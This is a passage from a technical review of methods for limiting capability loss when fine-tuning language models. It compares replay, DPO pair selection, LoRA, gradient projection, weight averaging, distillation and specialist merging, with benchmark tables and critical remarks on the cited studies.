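Most remedies for lost capability also weaken the behaviour the tuning was meant to teach, so a developer has to measure both. Sun and colleagues compared four remedies while training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to be safer with SFT and then DPO on 10,000 safety examples. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

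| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| No remedy | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 |

Mixing in general data and averaging the weights both restored some of the model's instruction following, but each removed over 40% of the safety gain. LoRA made the losses larger. Gradient projection, the team's own method, kept the safety gain and nearly all of the instruction following, though MMLU fell by 3 points. Results from one model and one task aren't enough to show which remedy is best, and there is other evidence for and against each.

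### Replaying old examples

Replay means mixing examples of earlier tasks into the new training, as OpenAI did with pretraining text for InstructGPT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent use, in a stage between pretraining and post-training that used 850 billion tokens, mostly about science and code. A tenth of the data came from the original pretraining set, to preserve basic knowledge. The developers also tried several learning rates and found that a peak of 5% of the pretraining maximum best balanced learning and forgetting.

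Too much replay can keep the model from learning the new behaviour. Sun's team added one general example for every safety example, but the general ones were much longer and made up about 84% of the tokens in SFT. That probably explains much of the lost safety gain. Adding them also raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. It is safer to set the replay share in tokens and start nearer to Beam's 10%.

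A company that adapts someone else's model rarely has the original training data, but the model can generate a substitute, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Before each new task, the current model answers prompts from earlier tasks, a scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones are added to the data for the next round of ordinary SFT. The model already gives these answers a high probability, so training on them changes it very little at first. If the new task makes them less likely, their loss rises, and training on them then moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

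The team trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each. The tasks included classifying statements about monetary policy and summarising meetings. The last column shows the average change in a task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of the whole sequence.

| Replayed examples | Share | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | −13.9 |
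| Original examples | 1% | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Model's own best answers | 1% | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| Original examples | 10% | 66.1 | −1.4 |
| Model's own best answers | 10% | 65.9 | −0.7 |
| Model's own worst answers | 10% | 65.0 | −3.5 |

Even 1% replay prevented most of the forgetting. Replaying the model's own answers reduced it further, but at 10% replay they gave no advantage in the final score. The answers had to be filtered, because replaying the worst ones caused more forgetting than replaying the original examples. This comparison suggests that the quality of the answers matters at least as much as their source, although the paper's abstract attributes the benefit to using the model's own answers.

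These results need replicating, because some of the printed numbers are inconsistent. The paper defines the final score as the average over the eight tasks. At 1% replay, the printed task scores average 65.5 for the original examples and 66.1 for the model's own answers, which would make the latter's lead 0.6 points instead of the reported 2.9. With the original examples, Qwen3 8B also scores exactly 0.40 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B on six of the eight tasks, which would be very unlikely for two different models.

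If no program can score the answers, they can be ranked by the model's own confidence. On average, this worked almost as well as using a scoring program, but it scored 59.6 against the program's 67.7 on an arithmetic task where the model was often confidently wrong. Tuning tends to make models overconfident, so it's worth checking a sample of the answers by hand.

### Leaving out damaging preference pairs

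Kim and colleagues reduce the damage from DPO by choosing which preference pairs to train on. Their main measure of risk is how strongly the untuned model already favours one answer over the other, per token:

$$\Delta = a_w - a_l$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the untuned model gives the preferred and the rejected answer. The team penalises a large Δ in either direction, because the model either already favours the preferred answer and has little to learn from the pair, or favours the rejected one so strongly that training has to reverse the preference. They also penalise pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, because DPO may then teach length instead of quality, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles general benchmark data, on the theory that these interfere most with existing skills. They scale each risk from 0 to 1, take a weighted sum, and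 keep the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. Scoring takes at most one pass through the untuned model.

The team tested each risk separately by sorting the pairs into five equal groups, from lowest risk to highest, and training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group. The average loss on five general benchmarks rose from 0.1 points in the lowest-risk group to 3.5 in the highest for the first measure, and from 0.4 to 2.2 for length. Similar vocabulary didn't increase the loss, but it cut the gain in preference accuracy from 3.8 points to 1.7.

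The next table gives the gain in preference accuracy, followed by the change in general ability.

| Model and goal | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | +3.8 / −5.4 | +3.2 / −2.1 | +4.6 / −0.9 |
| Llama 8B, harmlessness | +8.7 / −5.4 | +7.0 / −1.1 | +10.8 / −0.9 |
| Qwen 7B, helpfulness | +3.3 / −2.3 | +1.9 / −1.1 | +3.4 / −0.4 |
| Qwen 7B, harmlessness | +8.1 / −1.5 | +3.5 / −0.7 | +8.4 / −0.1 |

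Training on a random 5% of the data removed between half and four-fifths of the capability loss, so much of the benefit comes from training less. On Llama's harmlessness task, selection reduced the loss by only another 0.15 points, or about one more problem solved on the coding test. Selection's clearer advantage is that the model still learned at least as much as it did from the full dataset.

The full-data runs may also have been unusually harsh. They made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 5e-6, five times the highest rate Meng and colleagues used for preference training. Preference accuracy measures only how often the model gives the better answer in a pair a higher probability, so it can rise while the model's written answers get worse.

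### LoRA

LoRA limits the update instead of the data. For each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly.

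*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper cited by Tang and colleagues, states the usual view in its title, and CapTrack found the same trade-off. But LoRA restricts the rank of the weight change, not its size, so the change can still be large enough to do serious damage. When Sun's team ran DPO alone on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, IFEval fell from 67.3 to 59.0 with LoRA and to 41.2 with full training, while StrongReject ended about 10 points lower with LoRA than with full training. When SFT came before DPO, LoRA brought StrongReject to 99.9 but cut IFEval to 16.8, compared with 43.3 for full training. A developer who chooses LoRA should therefore search learning rates as carefully as with full training, and shouldn't rely on LoRA alone to preserve capabilities.

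### Gradient projection

Gradient projection lets all the weights change but blocks certain directions of movement. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Sun and colleagues take a small set of examples for each ability they want to protect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each set. They then remove from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies along those directions:

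$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

Here the $u_j$ are the protected directions, made orthogonal and scaled to length 1, and $\langle g,u_j\rangle$ is the inner product of $g$ and $u_j$.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its loss on general questions is (3, 4), so the protected direction is $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), and the safety gradient is (2, −4). An ordinary step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.2, 0.4), which raises the general loss by about 3 × (−0.2) + 4 × 0.4 = 1.0. The inner product of the safety gradient and $u$ is −2, so the projected gradient is (2, −4) + 2$u$ = (3.2, −2.4). The step becomes (−0.32, 0.24), which changes the general loss by about 3 × (−0.32) + 4 × 0.24 = 0. The new step still makes 80% of the original progress on safety.

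That zero is only a first-order approximation. The general loss is curved, so even a step at right angles to its gradient changes it slightly. This error shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the learning rate cuts the error per step to a quarter, though training then takes about twice as many steps. The gradient also changes as the weights move, so Sun's team recalculated the protected directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. In DPO, the SimpleQA score was 3.4% with these updates. When the team calculated the directions only once, it was 1.5%, about the same as with no projection.

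The method protects only what the reference examples cover. In the same DPO experiments, the SimpleQA score was 1.9% when only helpfulness was protected and 3.2% when only truthfulness was. The formula also removes the part of the safety gradient shared with a general ability, even when that part would have improved the ability. But 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough, and SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, over an hour less than SFT with replay.

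The paper's headline result overstates the benefit. For Qwen trained with SFT and then DPO, the "average gain", which is the average percentage change over ten benchmarks, rises from 34.0% to 42.7%. A benchmark with very low scores can dominate this average. About 7.5 points of the rise come from SimpleQA, where the model went from answering 0.5% of questions correctly to 3.0%. The 12-point difference on IFEval is much better evidence that projection helps. Sun's team leaves stronger comparisons with equal compute to later work. SFT at a lower learning rate would be a useful comparison, since lowering the learning rate alone achieved so much for Joshi and colleagues.

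### Averaging the weights from before and after

Weight interpolation needs no training. It mixes the weights from before and after tuning, with $\lambda$ as the tuned model's share:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Hu and colleagues mostly used a version that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but they found the same pattern with both. These results are for Gemma 3 12B. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, a higher score means safer output.

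| Tuned model's share | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 80% | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 52.9% | 58.1 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

An equal mixture beat both the base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro and halved the tuned model's calibration error. Similarly, a Llama 3.1 8B mixture with a 70% share scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one, and calibration error fell from 0.320 to 0.065. Hu's team picked the best of several mixtures using the same questions that produced these scores, so some of the smaller gains may be luck. The best mixture scored over 4 points higher than the tuned model at 12 and 27 billion parameters,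 but gained very little in the smaller Gemma models.

Hu and colleagues suggest equal shares as a simple default. For Gemma 3 12B, that default lowers the IFEval score by 30 points and removes all of the tuning's improvement on ToxiGen. Giving the base model a 10% share removes about two-thirds of that improvement but leaves IFEval almost unchanged, so a developer who tested only accuracy and instruction following would miss the loss. Hu and colleagues call for thorough safety testing of any mixture.

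Harmon and colleagues, however, found in their large comparison of post-trained models that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. In CapTrack, merging recovered old skills but lost some of the new one. Merging is reasonable to try because it requires almost nothing beyond running the tests, but a developer shouldn't plan a training run on the assumption that it will repair the damage.

### Distilling from the earlier model

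On-policy distillation can restore lost behaviour by using the earlier model as a teacher. The tuned model answers a general prompt, and the earlier model gives its probability for each token of that answer. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{earlier}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the tuned model gives a token a probability of 50% and the earlier model gives it 5%, that token adds 2.3 nats to the measured difference between the two models. The tuned model writes the training text, so the corrections apply to mistakes it makes itself. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, contrasts this with training a student to copy a teacher's own answers, where one early mistake can lead the student into situations its training never covered.

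The company tried the repair on Qwen3 8B after training it on internal documents. Yiran, in a set of notes, reproduces the scores.

| Version | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered 4 of the 6 points still missing on IFEval, and the document score rose too. But the chat data had already prevented most of the loss, since IFEval was 34 points higher with that data than without it. The example is therefore stronger evidence for replay than for distillation, and it doesn't show whether distillation could have repaired the model trained on documents alone.

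The answers need to be sampled again as the model changes. Thinking Machines found that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of a model's own answers lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. It attributed the drop to the model changing while the answers stayed the same.

The choice of prompts also matters, because on the new task the earlier model would pull the tuned one back towards its old, worse answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning, where the teacher also sees a correct example, can similarly limit how well a model learns a new task. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) used it to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to call software tools. The model kept its old abilities, but its tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%.

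### Training specialists separately

Several developers of open-weight models now use distillation to prevent one skill from damaging another. They train a separate copy of the model, or specialist, for each skill, then teach a single student from all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve, including one for safety and one for abstaining. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten.

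In Motif 3, the student model answers a prompt and the specialist model for that field scores each token the student generated. Solar Open 2's specialists instead give probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the student more information but takes more computation.

In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a model combining six specialists in tasks involving images and text kept 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. In another setting with five fields, the figures were 97.5% and 94.1%. The method merges the specialists' weights, then distils on questions that the specialists can solve and the student can't. A frozen copy of the student serves as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting. The method assumes that all the specialists started from the same model and are the same size.

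*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that merging alone kept 99.0% of the specialists' gains for Qwen3 8B but only 87.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Merging worked better when the specialists' fields overlapped less. Building a merged model took minutes on ordinary processors, but choosing the best one still required tests on GPUs. Reinforcement learning on all the fields at once also kept most of the gains, but changing the recipe for one field may require retuning the whole run.

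*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the plain average with a calculation for each layer. It looks for the weights $W$ that come closest to reproducing each specialist's output on that specialist's own inputs. This is a least-squares problem with the solution

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_i C_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1}$$

where $W_i$ are the weights of specialist $i$ and $C_i$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over its inputs $x$. If every specialist sees the same kind of input, the result is a plain average. Otherwise, each specialist has most influence on the input patterns that it uses most.

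These percentages measure what the specialists learned. They don't show what happened to abilities that no specialist covered, so the combined model still needs the full capability test.

### Leaving the original model in place

A developer can also avoid the loss by having the original model write the final answer, a method Tang and colleagues call SFT-as-context. The tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The team tested this on 19 pairs of original and tuned models, with 8 pairs for mathematics, 8 for coding and 3 for estimating nutrition.

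| Test | Original | Tuned | Original, given the tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0% | 45.1% | 74.8% |
| Error in nutrition estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Replies in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

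On almost every test, the combination came close to the better of the two models. It also helped when one request needed both skills, such as estimating the nutrition in a meal described in another language and replying in that language. The extra pass doesn't explain the improvement, because when the original model saw its own first answer instead of the tuned model's, its nutrition error stayed high, at 36.6.

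The method also works with closed models, because it only passes text between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a nutrition error of 17.4 alone and 14.1 with answers from a tuned Qwen3 4B, which had an error of 16.5 alone.

This method needs two models and two answers for every request, and the original model has to be good enough to use the tuned model's answer. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, a 7-billion-parameter original often returned only the final answer in a box. With the tuned answers, it followed the rules 7.5 points less often than it did alone, compared with a gap of 1.8 points for 32-billion-parameter models. All of the tuned models had learned skills rather than a tone or a habit of refusing, which might not survive when the original model writes the final answer.

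If a system prompt produces the desired behaviour, training may be unnecessary. Removing the prompt restores the original behaviour. The prompt can still lower accuracy while it is in use, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues asked models to be warm.

### Which remedy to try first

The right starting point depends on what the model has lost. Several of these suggestions rest on thin evidence, as the last column shows.

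| Loss | First remedy to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities fall during SFT | Lower the learning rate, then replay some old data | Good, but thin on the best share of old data |
| General abilities fall during DPO | Use fewer pairs, and drop those the untuned model already ranks strongly either way | Thin: one study of two models |
| Safety training harms instruction following | Gradient projection | Thin: one team's tests on small models |
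| The model becomes overconfident | Mix in some of the original weights, then retest safety | Good for calibration in three model families |
| The model answers the wrong task or in the wrong format | Change the prompt, then retrain briefly if that fails | Good that such losses are often reversible, thin on how much retraining is enough |
| Learning new documents harms chat behaviour | Mix in chat data, then distil from the earlier model | Thin for distillation: one model |
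| One request needs both old and new skills | Give the tuned model's answer to the original model | Fairly good: 19 model pairs, but one study |
| Knowledge is gone from the weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with replay | Thin: none of these experiments isolates erased knowledge |
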